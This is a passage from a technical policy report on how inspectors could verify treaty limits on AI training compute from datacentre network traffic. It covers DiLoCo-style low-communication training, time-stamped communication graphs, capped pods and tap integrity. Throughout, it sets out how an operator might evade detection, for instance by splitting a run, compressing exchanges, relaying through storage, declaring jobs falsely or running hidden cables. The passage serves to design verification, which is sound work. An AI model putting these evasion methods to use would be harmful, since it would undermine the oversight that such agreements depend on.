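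Traffic can supply part of that information. An inspector can learn little about N from the volume of a ring all-reduce, but a lot about the size of the model. In the 512-accelerator job, an inspector who assumed two-byte gradients could calculate from the ring transfers that the model has 110 billion parameters. If the inspector also knew the number of values per token, the pipeline transfers would give about 1.05 million tokens per step across the eight copies of the model.

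Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each step needs about 6.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. With 30-second steps, the job would perform 6.0 × 10²² operations in 30 days. If its accelerators were H100s, the hardware method at 40 per cent utilisation would give 5.2 × 10²³, nearly nine times as much. The two methods would agree only if utilisation were below 5 per cent. An inspector who found this gap would need to ask why the accelerators were so slow, or whether they were also doing work that the traffic didn't show.

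The architecture method requires the number of values per token and the number of bytes per value. Flow records contain neither, so the inspector would have to get them from the operator or guess. Sending each gradient value in one byte instead of two would halve the traffic and make the model look half its real size.

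## One large run or many small jobs

Treaty limits apply to the operations that go into one model, so the legality of two groups of accelerators' work can depend on whether they are training the same model. For example, the 1,024 H100s that performed 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days might form two groups of 512. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow both groups to run unrelated jobs with approval, but would ban the run if they were training one model together.

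Other rules in the draft depend on the same judgement. The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, and chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or if their owner has networked them to work together. The draft's definition of a training run covers initial training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings.

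An inspector who wants to enforce such limits from traffic records relies on this argument:

1. A run above the limit needs many accelerators.
2. Accelerators that train the same model must exchange data often.
3. The inspector can record those exchanges.
4. Therefore, a run above the limit appears in the records as one large group, and a building with only small groups has no such run.

### How many accelerators a banned run needs

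About 975 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could reach the ban threshold in 30 days, but an operator willing to wait could reach it with 80 in a year or 40 in two years.

Newer chips reduce the number further. NVIDIA's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so a rack of 72 accelerators this fast would reach the threshold in about six months. A Google pod of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, at 4.59 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, would take about a week. Neither system would need to send any training data over the scale-out network, so the inspector's graph could be empty during a banned run.

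A higher limit would make the argument much stronger. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 97,500 H100s for 30 days, or about 49 of those racks for a year. The draft's limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. It is set low because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

### Dividing the work

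An operator can also divide a large run among several small groups. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) raise this problem for proposals to exempt data centres with few AI chips. Several sites with 5,000 chips each, for example, could carry out one large run together. Without limits on training, developers would probably use a few large data centres, but a ban would give violators a reason to spread training across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small sites.

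For the same reason, the number of accelerators per customer is weak evidence when one state is checking another. A government that controls every account in a building can split one run across as many accounts as it likes.

Splitting a run across accounts defeats a per-customer count, but it does not change the communication graph. Suppose the 512-accelerator job runs under eight accounts, with one copy of the model in each. Each account has only 64 accelerators, but the gradient rings still pass through all eight accounts at every step. Union-find would group the endpoints the same way, because it uses only their addresses.

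A job split between distant sites still exchanges data between them. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. The job ran at more than 96 per cent of its single-site speed. An inspector with records from Chicago alone would find 1,536 local GPUs and perhaps some of the Virginia endpoints that exchanged data with them. The inspector would need records from both sites, and a way to match their addresses, to count all the GPUs in the job.

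Dividing a run is a more serious problem for the inspector if the parts rarely need to communicate.

### Training that synchronises rarely

In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of a model combine their gradients after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over internet connections would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids most of these exchanges.

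Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the method and a newer version of it. Each of M groups of accelerators starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy on different data for H steps. Group m ends with parameters θₘ. The groups then calculate how far each copy has moved and take the average:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ), summed over the M groups.

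A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ, and every group starts the next round from the updated θ. For example, suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 in one group and 0.94 in another. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is their average, 0.08. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produces much better models than simple averaging.

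The accelerators within each group still exchange data at every step, so the inspector can find the groups in the usual way. Total traffic between groups falls by a factor of H, but each exchange is as large as before. For the 110-billion-parameter model, each group must share about 220 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If 64 accelerators with 400-gigabit links split the transfer, it could take less than a tenth of a second.

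The drift between step times is another clue. With the same 0.2-second standard deviation as before, two groups typically drift about 6 seconds apart over 500 steps. They must then wait for each other so they can synchronise, and the gap returns to roughly zero instead of continuing to grow.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes this clue because no group waits for another. The groups send their parameters to servers without accelerators, which combine whatever has arrived and send back updates. Training continues if a group fails, runs slowly or leaves. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on eight groups with two types of TPU, and the slowest group was 18 per cent behind the fastest. The groups all contribute to one training run, but they are not coupled groups as defined here, since each can proceed without the others' messages.

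The new method also removes the gaps of several hours between synchronisations, because the software divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step. With the 110-billion-parameter model, each group would send and receive about 9 gigabytes per step. Any one-minute record would contain some of this traffic, but all of it would pass through the servers that combine the updates. An inspector who removed those servers from the graph as ordinary infrastructure would report eight separate jobs.

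### A test on two servers

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* how much traffic remains between servers when training uses DiLoCo. They were testing caps on the bandwidth between servers, but their measurements are also useful for grouping. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two servers with two A100 accelerators each, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. One version exchanged data between the servers at every step, and the other used DiLoCo and synchronised every 500 steps.

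| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 2 GB a second throughout, over 10 TB in total |
| DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB a second, about 100 GB in total |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB a second |
| Text generation | About 10 kB a second |

DiLoCo cut total traffic by a factor of about 100, but its bursts were still at least 15,000 times the rate of text generation and 200 times the peaks of image generation. The real bursts were probably faster, because the monitor recorded traffic only every 15 seconds and the researchers averaged the readings.

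The test used only four accelerators and two servers, so there was no need to work out which servers belonged together. The model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 gigabytes covers only a handful of exchanges. In the text test, the model fitted on a single server, but companies often spread a large mixture-of-experts model over many servers, which exchange tokens at every layer. The low figure for text generation therefore describes traffic between separate copies of a model and could be far too low for servers that share one copy.

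Sarbakysh and Moskvin also made rough estimates for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. If each training step takes 10 seconds, ordinary data-parallel training moves about 270 gigabytes a second in and out of each group. A group of 72 accelerators running inference needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges would reduce the training figure to an average of 0.54 gigabytes a second, which is still almost 400 times the inference figure.

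Compression could remove most of this margin. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that sent only the largest changes and stored each in two bits, which cut the volume more than 146-fold compared with sending every change in full. If the DeepSeek-R1 example used the same compression and still synchronised every 500 steps, two groups would each average about 7 megabytes a second, only five times the estimate for inference.

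The exchanges would still be recognisable as bursts, because each group would send about 18 gigabytes at once every 83 minutes. Inference at 1.4 megabytes a second would take more than three and a half hours to move that much. The Covenant run synchronised every 30 steps, so it does not show how well a model would learn with this compression and 500-step gaps together.

### The largest low-communication runs

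As of March 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest training run distributed across computers around the world, in both model size and computation. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could take part. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, training for 20 minutes and then exchanging results for an average of 70 seconds.

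Lidin and colleagues compare it with two earlier projects, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a later run with a larger model but much less training. The operation counts in the table are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The Google entry is the largest test of Decoupled DiLoCo by this measure.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Exchanges between groups |
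|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | After every 38 minutes of training |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Every step, compressed |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | One fragment every step |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | After every 20 minutes of training |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Between copies, after every 100 minutes of training |

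Covenant-72B used about half the draft's ban threshold for operations and 48 times its approval threshold. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, so the average contribution was less than 7 × 10²¹ operations. An inspector who assessed each participant separately would conclude that the average participant needed no approval.

The participants also never exchanged training data directly. Each uploaded its changes to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded them. At the stated compression, an upload was about 2 gigabytes, and a participant downloaded up to 38 gigabytes of changes from the other 19. An inspector who removed storage traffic, as is usual, would delete every connection between the participants. To find the run, the inspector would have to notice that up to 20 groups were uploading and downloading similar amounts at the same times, about every 21 minutes.

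Orion-100B divided the model itself among sites. It used three copies, each with 16 pipeline stages, and ran each stage on a single A100, for a total of 48 accelerators in five data centres in the United States. Compression reduced each transfer between stages from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, and training ran about 65 per cent as fast as it would on accelerators in one place. Because the stages exchange data constantly, this kind of run produces frequent, small transfers between sites instead of occasional large ones. The run lasted only about two days.

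The performance of the resulting models limits how far operators can reduce communication. Cruz says it is well established that DiLoCo remains stable with up to 500 steps between exchanges. Lidin and colleagues say that the 100-step gaps in INTELLECT-1 somewhat reduced performance. Douillard and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion parameters. If future methods need only a few small exchanges in a whole run, an inspector will have much less evidence that separate groups are training the same model.

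### Choosing a time window

Suppose two groups take 30 seconds per step, the typical figure that Liu and colleagues give for Alibaba, and synchronise every 500 steps. Their exchanges are then 15,000 seconds apart, or about four hours and ten minutes. If each exchange lasts a second or less, a random one-minute window has about a 0.4 per cent chance (60/15,000) of including one. An inspector who recorded one random minute a day for 30 days would have an 11 per cent chance of seeing any exchange, although about 173 would take place in that time.

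Longer exchanges are easier to catch. If an exchange lasts d seconds and recurs every T seconds, a window of w seconds has a (w + d)/T chance of including at least part of it. In the Covenant run, the average exchange took 70 seconds in a cycle of 1,270, so a one-minute window has about a 10 per cent chance of including part of one.

Longer windows also catch more exchanges, but they connect unrelated jobs that used the same servers at different times. The table compares the chance that a window catches a DiLoCo exchange with the average number of jobs it would connect on one server if each job lasted an hour and the next began immediately.

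| Window | Chance of including an exchange | One-hour jobs connected on one server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.4% | 1 |
| 1 hour | 24% | 2 |
| 4 hours 10 minutes | 100% | About 5 |
| 1 day | 100%, with five or six exchanges | 25 |

Suppose group A on servers 1 to 32 and group B on servers 33 to 64 train one model with DiLoCo all day. Job C uses servers 65 to 96 until noon, and unrelated job D uses servers 81 to 112 from one o'clock. A graph of the whole day correctly connects A with B but also connects C with D, because both used servers 81 to 96. A graph of a typical minute correctly keeps C and D apart but shows A and B as separate jobs.

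Keeping only edges that appear in eight of ten successive minutes would not help either. The edge between A and B appears in only one minute out of 250, so this rule would delete it as a stray flow.

### Graphs with time stamps

The inspector can avoid this trade-off by recording when each edge was active. A time-stamped graph has the same nodes and edges as an ordinary communication graph, but each edge also has a list of the times and sizes of its transfers. The inspector could then look for runs in four steps:

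1. Build a graph for each minute and find the groups in it.
2. Match groups in successive minutes that have nearly the same members, and record when each group started and ended.
3. List the large transfers between groups that were active at the same time, including transfers that passed through a storage or control server.
4. Treat two groups as possible parts of one run if these transfers recur.

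In the example, C and D share servers but never exchange data, so they become separate groups with separate start and end times. A and B remain active all day and exchange data five or six times, always after 500 steps and in similar amounts in each direction.

The matching in the second step has to allow for repairs. If one of group A's 32 servers fails and another replaces it, the old and new lists share 31 of 33 servers, or 94 per cent. C and D share 16 of 48, or 33 per cent. With a cutoff of 80 per cent, the repaired group would still count as the same group, while C and D would count as separate groups.

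This method needs little storage. The 512-accelerator job has 1,408 large entries in its flow matrix. Saving one row per entry for every minute of a 30-day month would produce about 61 million rows, or 3 gigabytes at 50 bytes per row. The collector must run continuously, but it can discard the individual packet records once it has added them up.

Compressed exchanges require a different byte threshold. If two groups of 64 accelerators shared the 110-billion-parameter model with the compression used for Covenant-72B, each accelerator would send about 47 megabytes per exchange. A threshold of 100 megabytes a minute for each pair of endpoints would remove all 64 connections. Summing the traffic between the two groups first would give 3 gigabytes in each direction, well above the threshold.

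Sampling also detects whole groups of transfers more reliably than single ones. A switch that samples one packet in 10,000 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing a 47-megabyte transfer completely, but almost no chance of missing all 64 transfers in a group.

Time-stamped graphs need complete coverage over time, which Cankaya's low-cost tap design doesn't provide because its selector monitors only one fibre in 256 at any moment. If a fibre carried a brief exchange every four hours and ten minutes, or 173 in a month, the selector would have about a 49 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the groups used 64 of the 256 fibres at once, it would almost certainly catch some exchanges during the month, but perhaps too few to identify all the members.

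### Jobs that share a model in other ways

Accelerators can contribute to the same model without exchanging gradients, and those that exchange large amounts of data may not be training together. The table shows the traffic to expect in six situations and how the draft agreement's definitions would probably apply to each.

| Relationship between groups | Large transfers | When they occur | One training run under the draft? |
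|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo groups | Parameter changes, both ways | Every few minutes or hours | Yes |
| Training and generation groups in reinforcement learning | New weights, mostly one way | After one or more updates | Probably |
| Trials in a search for good settings | None needed | Never | Yes, if the search is large |
| A run before and after a restart | A full checkpoint, through storage | Once per restart | Yes |
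| Fine-tuning jobs that start from one model | Weights, through storage | At the start of each job | No, each is a separate run |
| A training group and inference servers | Weights, one way | When the operator deploys a new version | No |

These patterns come from how the methods work, not from tests of grouping software. They are weaker evidence if the operator wants to conceal a run, because the operator could disguise or imitate any of them.

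In **reinforcement learning**, a model generates answers, software scores them, and training updates the model to make good answers more likely. Large jobs often use separate groups of accelerators for generation and training. Suppose 512 accelerators train the 110-billion-parameter model and 1,536 others generate answers. After an update, the training group sends 220 gigabytes of new weights to each copy of the model in the generation group. The generation group sends back about 4 megabytes per million tokens of answers, at four bytes per token.

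A byte threshold would probably filter out the answers and leave what looks like one-way delivery of weights. The inspector would then have to decide whether the job uses 512 accelerators or 2,048. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the operations used to generate answers count. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, but they did not test whether their bandwidth limits would detect it.

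**Searches for good settings.** Engineers often train many versions of a model with different settings, such as the size of each update, and keep the best one. The versions don't need to exchange any data. In the earlier example, 125 jobs of eight H100s each perform 8 × 10²¹ operations in 29 days. If they were all trials in one search, under the draft they could count as a single run of 10²⁴ operations, even though the inspector had correctly identified 125 separate jobs. Each job would fit on one server, so it might leave no traffic between accelerators on the scale-out network.

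Other traffic could suggest that the trials belong to one search, for example if they start at the same time, read the same training data from storage and report to the same control server. This wouldn't prove it, because unrelated teams may also use the same data and scheduling software. To confirm it, the inspector would need the operator's experiment records or the trials' settings.

When a run stops and resumes on other servers, the new group has to load the old group's checkpoint. With Adam, a common optimiser, a full checkpoint often takes about 12 bytes per parameter, four for the parameter and eight for two running averages. For the 110-billion-parameter model, this is about 1.3 terabytes. If one group writes 1.3 terabytes to storage and stops, and another then reads the same amount and shows the same flow sizes, the second is probably continuing the first group's run. The inspector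 should add their operations together, even if the groups have no servers in common.

**Fine-tuning from one model.** A fine-tuning job also starts by reading a saved model, but it usually needs only the weights, which are 220 gigabytes in this example. The smaller read helps distinguish fine-tuning from a restart. However, some fine-tuning jobs load the whole checkpoint, and operators can save models in other formats.

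This distinction could determine whether the operator has broken the agreement. Suppose ten teams fine-tune the same older model, using 2 × 10²² operations each. As separate runs, all ten are below the draft's ceiling of 10²³ for models that predate it. An inspector who treated them as one job because they read the same file would report a run of 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the ceiling. The time-stamped graph would show ten groups reading the same weights and then exchanging no further traffic with each other, so the inspector should count them separately.

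Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, so groups using it have much less data to synchronise. If 1 per cent of the weights in the 110-billion-parameter model changed, each full exchange would contain 2.2 gigabytes instead of 220. LoRA groups that also synchronised rarely could be hard to distinguish from separate fine-tuning jobs.

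When a company deploys a new model, it may copy the weights to hundreds of inference servers in a short time. If the training group sends the weights directly, union-find will add every inference server to the training job. 100 copies of the 110-billion-parameter model would total 22 terabytes, far above any threshold meant to remove stray traffic.

An inspector could use the direction of traffic to separate these servers from the training group. In the two-server test, loading a model for inference briefly exceeded the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. But model loading sends data only one way, while gradients travel both ways, so the inspector could ignore a single one-way transfer when forming groups. The generation group in a reinforcement-learning job also receives its weights one way, however. To tell it from ordinary inference servers, the inspector would need to check whether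 new weights keep arriving and whether small files of answers go back to the training group.

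## Checking declared jobs against the traffic

If the operator first lists its jobs and the servers each one used, an inspector only has to test that one division of servers against the traffic records. Without a list, the inspector has to find the right division from the records alone. Ten servers can be divided into jobs in 115,975 ways, and the records often fit several of them.

A useful list would give each job's servers and network cards, its start and end times, its parallelism settings and any outside machines it exchanges data with. From the settings of the 512-accelerator job, the inspector could calculate which 960 pairs should exchange data over the network and how many bytes each should send. A list also makes gaps in the records easier to interpret. LLMPrism's matching rule can split that job into eight pieces if eight network cards are missing from the records, but an inspector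 with a list would know which cards were missing and could ask why.

Cankaya suggests that operators also label each transfer with a job number, the type of data and the training step. The labels would add negligible traffic and let the inspector match a recorded transfer to a declared job. An operator could write false labels, so the inspector would still need to check that the declaration is true.

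### Testing a single job

For each declared job, the inspector can ask:

1. Does the job's traffic connect all its members, once the inspector has joined the rails by server?
2. Does any traffic cross the job's declared boundary?
3. Does that traffic have a declared purpose, and do its size, direction and timing fit?

If traffic doesn't connect all the members of a declared job, the collector may have missed some records, or the operator may have declared two jobs as one. The second possibility matters if the operator had approval to train one model and used half the accelerators to train another.

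Traffic that crosses the boundary is often legitimate. Suppose the operator declares that a job training the 110-billion-parameter model saves a checkpoint every four hours. The inspector should see about 1.3 terabytes going to storage each time and almost nothing coming back. If the job instead writes 220 gigabytes and soon after reads 220 gigabytes that another job wrote, the pattern fits a DiLoCo exchange much better than a checkpoint.

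The inspector should also check that every network card with training traffic belongs to a declared job. Otherwise an operator could pass all three tests by leaving a job off the list.

Some false declarations would still pass. If an operator declares one 512-accelerator job as two jobs of 256 on the same 64 servers, there may be no network traffic across the declared boundary, so the inspector would have to compare step times instead.

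An operator could also invent a purpose for a transfer and make the transfer's size fit that purpose. To catch this, the inspector would need to check the contents. Baker and colleagues call this problem unsolved, but suggest either working out from the declared code what the data should contain, or reconstructing the code from the data.

### Comparing two groupings

A data centre may have hundreds of declared jobs, so a summary of how well the list matches the traffic would be useful. Pairwise precision and recall provide one by counting pairs of accelerators:

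precision = pairs grouped together by both ÷ pairs grouped together by the traffic

recall = pairs grouped together by both ÷ pairs grouped together by the declaration

Researchers testing grouping software know the correct groups, but an inspector doesn't. The inspector's scores therefore measure how well the groups inferred from traffic match the declared jobs, and either could be wrong.

Suppose an operator declares 32 jobs of 256 accelerators each, but the traffic connects all 8,192 accelerators into one group. Each declared job has 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs of accelerators, which makes 1,044,480 pairs for all 32 jobs. The traffic group has 8,192 × 8,191 / 2 = 33,550,336 pairs. It includes every declared pair, so recall is 100 per cent, but precision is 3.1 per cent.

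If the accelerators are H100s training one model at 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold in less than four days. A single group of 256 would take 114 days. But the score would be the same if the 32 jobs were separate and either the inspector had forgotten to remove a shared storage server or 31 stray transfers linked the jobs in a chain. To tell these cases apart, the inspector has to check the traffic between the declared jobs for gradient exchanges at every step, which point to a single run.

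Low recall suggests the opposite problem, that the inspector has split single jobs into several groups. If the inspector forgot to join the rails, for example, each declared job would appear as eight groups of 32, giving 100 per cent precision but only 12 per cent recall.

A high score can also hide a serious violation, because the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of a job's size. Suppose one declared job uses 8,192 accelerators for three days and stays below the ban threshold. In the same building, four declared jobs of 256 accelerators each are parts of a single run of 1,024, which will pass the threshold in 30 days. The traffic groups contain 34,074,112 pairs, and the declaration also groups 33,680,896 of them, so precision is 98.8 per cent. Almost all of the matching pairs come from the large legal job.

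Scoring each traffic group separately would reveal the problem, because the declaration keeps together all the pairs in the large job but only 25 per cent of the pairs in the group of 1,024. The inspector could then estimate how many operations that group will perform and compare the total with the limit.

### False alarms

Testing every job separately creates more opportunities for error. If a hypothetical test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest jobs, and its errors are independent, an inspector who tests 32 jobs has a 28 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Users submit roughly 7,200 jobs a day to the larger of Meta's research clusters, where the same test would produce about 72 false alarms a day.

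Most alarms would be false if violations were rare. Suppose that one job in 10,000 breaks the rules, and that the test catches 95 per cent of violations but also flags 1 per cent of honest jobs. Among 10,000 jobs, it would flag about 100 honest ones and at most one dishonest one, so fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

A second independent test with the same error rate would cut the 72 daily false alarms to less than one. In practice, the two tests might fail together. For example, an unlisted storage server could make many jobs look connected and make their traffic rise and fall at the same times.

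Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that inspectors can't tell from a mismatch in the records whether the cause was cheating, a hardware error or faulty analysis software. If they treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but operators who can blame any mismatch on a malfunction have less reason to fear getting caught. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps for investigating a mismatch, with the operator disclosing more at each step until they could establish the cause.

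### Pods with capped links

A treaty could also require wiring that sets the largest possible job boundary, leaving inspectors less to infer. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into pods, with fast links between the chips in each pod and very slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough to carry inference queries and answers but too slow for training across pods. The aim would be to make a large training run take, for example, 100 times as long. An inspector would only need to count the bytes entering and leaving each pod.

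Lucid Computing's 2026 design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, develops this idea. Each pod is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators, large enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. A device on the pod's outside link limits traffic to 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid estimates that even a pod handling many images would take in no more than 60 megabytes a second.

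Pods can't contact each other directly. A router sends each incoming request to a pod picked at random from at least 100. This is meant to stop an operator from spreading a model over several pods, because each pod would have to send its results to the particular pod that holds the model's next layers.

Lucid estimates that the design would slow the training of a 60-trillion-parameter model by a factor of at least 350. The formula for the slowdown is

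slowdown ≥ t × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β).

Here t is the number of tokens per second each pod could process without the cap, S is the number of pipeline stages, b is the number of bytes sent between stages per token, f is the share of pods that hold the right stage, and β is the cap. A model this large needs at least 16 pods, even if the operator uses the processors' memory as well as the accelerators'. With t = 12,000, S = 16, b = 32,000, f = 1/16 and β = 125 million, the slowdown is about 1,500. Lucid then assumes the operator could compress the data fourfold, which reduces the slowdown to about 370.

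This estimate comes from the design's proposer, Lucid, which had not built the system or let anyone try to defeat it. An AI research tool produced the calculation. The value of t also seems too high, because it relies on a peak speed of about 10¹⁶ operations a second per accelerator. NVIDIA quotes that speed for calculations where the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The ordinary peak is half that, and using it would cut the slowdown to about 185.

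The estimate depends on the random routing. Lucid acknowledges that an operator who could choose which pods each router served might put only pods with the same pipeline stage behind one router. Any pod the router picked would then be correct, and the slowdown could fall to about 25. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

The design leaves a lot of training possible. Lucid excludes models that fit in one pod, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod. At Lucid's figure of eight bytes per parameter for training, the accelerator memory in one pod could hold a model with 1.7 trillion parameters. A rack of 72 accelerators could exceed the draft treaty's ban threshold in about six months, so the design would not enforce that limit.

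Lucid says the cap and the router would at least stop these smaller models from training efficiently across several pods. That is doubtful for DiLoCo, because every pod needs the same averaged parameters, so it matters much less which pod receives each piece. At the capped speed, sending 220 gigabytes takes 29 minutes each way. Pods that synchronised every 500 ten-second steps would have 83 minutes between exchanges, enough for both transfers. An inspector might notice that the pods were using far more bandwidth than inference normally needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the broader objection that an operator could split a large run into tasks that each obey the limit.

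A tighter cap would help. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second after their two-server test, and at that rate each 220-gigabyte transfer would take 61 hours. But the same limit would block much of the image traffic that Lucid expects from a busy 72-accelerator pod.

Companies using pods would also have to handle web searches and code execution outside them. Loading the 6-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take 13 hours at the capped speed, so operators would probably want a separate, inspected route for model weights.

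### Keeping traffic records confidential

The calculations that help an inspector check a job would also help a competitor study it. A competitor could use the traffic of the 512-accelerator job, for example, to work out roughly how large the model is and how the company divided it among accelerators. A time-stamped graph would also show when the run started, how often it failed and when it ended, which might indicate that a new product was coming.

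Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic reports could reveal something about a company's models, but think the risk is easy to reduce, partly because the company could encrypt the data. Their system reports only traffic totals. A full communication graph reveals more, and encrypting the contents doesn't hide the addresses, sizes or times used to build it.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes software that infers the topic of a user's question to a chatbot from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets in the reply. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work that used similar information to identify which model was answering. Both papers concern traffic between users and AI services, so they don't show how accurately someone could identify a model from the traffic between accelerators.

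In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this kind of problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure. They assume a future treaty might cover military and intelligence uses of AI, where even the size and timing of a job could be secret.

**Hashed records.** The taps could send the inspector only hashes, while the operator keeps the original records. In Cankaya and colleagues' design for links to the outside world, an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

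Hashes prevent the operator from changing a record later, but an inspector can't build a communication graph from them. Replacing only the addresses with hashes would preserve the graph, but the parallelism and transfer sizes would still be visible. Short records also need extra protection. With 8,192 endpoints there are only about 67 million possible source-destination pairs, so a computer could hash them all and look for matches. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing would prevent this.

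**Random samples.** The inspector could choose some of the hashed records at random and ask the operator to reveal the originals. The operator could not predict which records would be chosen, so every record would have to be accurate. If two groups exchange data during one minute in every 250, as in the earlier DiLoCo example, the inspector would need about 750 random minutes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exchange. That is less than 2 per cent of a 30-day month.

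Sampling whole minutes of traffic hides most of a job's history, but a single minute of complete records can be enough to work out the job's parallelism. Revealing individual flows instead would protect the operator better but make it much harder to find groups.

In a **jointly trusted facility**, the inspector would not need to see any of the original records. Cankaya's system overview proposes an isolated room in the operator's data centre with computers from both sides. The operator enters the records the inspector selected, and each side's computers check them against the hashes and run the same analysis. Nothing leaves the room unless the results agree. For job boundaries, the result could be a single yes or no for each declared job. A little information could still leak, because a computer could fail on purpose as a signal, so Cankaya suggests limiting the number of faults.

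This option protects the operator best while still letting the inspector use the full graph, but it is the hardest to build. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the inspector's side supplies and guards the computers while the operator controls what information leaves. Harack and colleagues propose a whole data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya's overview, presented as a working draft, focuses on links to the outside world. Checking job boundaries would also require flow records from the network between accelerators, and these records are small enough to store.

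### Trusting the taps and the wiring

These checks would be of little use if the operator could send data around the taps. A hidden 400-gigabit-per-second cable between two declared jobs could carry a 220-gigabyte DiLoCo exchange in 4.4 seconds. Only one server in each job would need the cable, because that server could pass the data to the others over the job's normal links.

Occasional inspections might miss a hidden connection. If two of 1,024 servers have one, an inspector who opens 100 at random has only a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. A 95 per cent chance would require opening about 800. Cankaya's overview therefore combines random inspections with continuous monitoring of the building, the tap cables and everyone who enters. Lucid also calls for inspectors to look inside the servers for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

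Accidental radio signals are much less of a concern for training. Cankaya's research note on taps cites laboratory experiments that sent about 1,000 bits a second over three metres using the radio signals from a computer's memory. At that rate, sending 220 gigabytes would take 56 years.

Each tap must also record every transfer it is supposed to, with the correct time and no forged entries, and deliver its records without interference. Cankaya recommends that the taps sign their records so the inspector can detect changes. An unexplained gap should count as a failed check, since otherwise an operator could disconnect a tap during each exchange to hide it.

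Each side also has reason to distrust taps made by the other, since the operator could have altered them or the inspector could have hidden spying equipment in them. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine, scanning the finished devices, and dismantling a random sample for a more thorough check. The inspector could also put the taps in tamper-evident enclosures.

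Finally, the inspector needs an accurate wiring plan that shows which card belongs to which server and which links have no tap. Two declared jobs in the same 72-accelerator rack could communicate over untapped links, so the inspector could not tell from a lack of recorded traffic between them whether they were training the same model.
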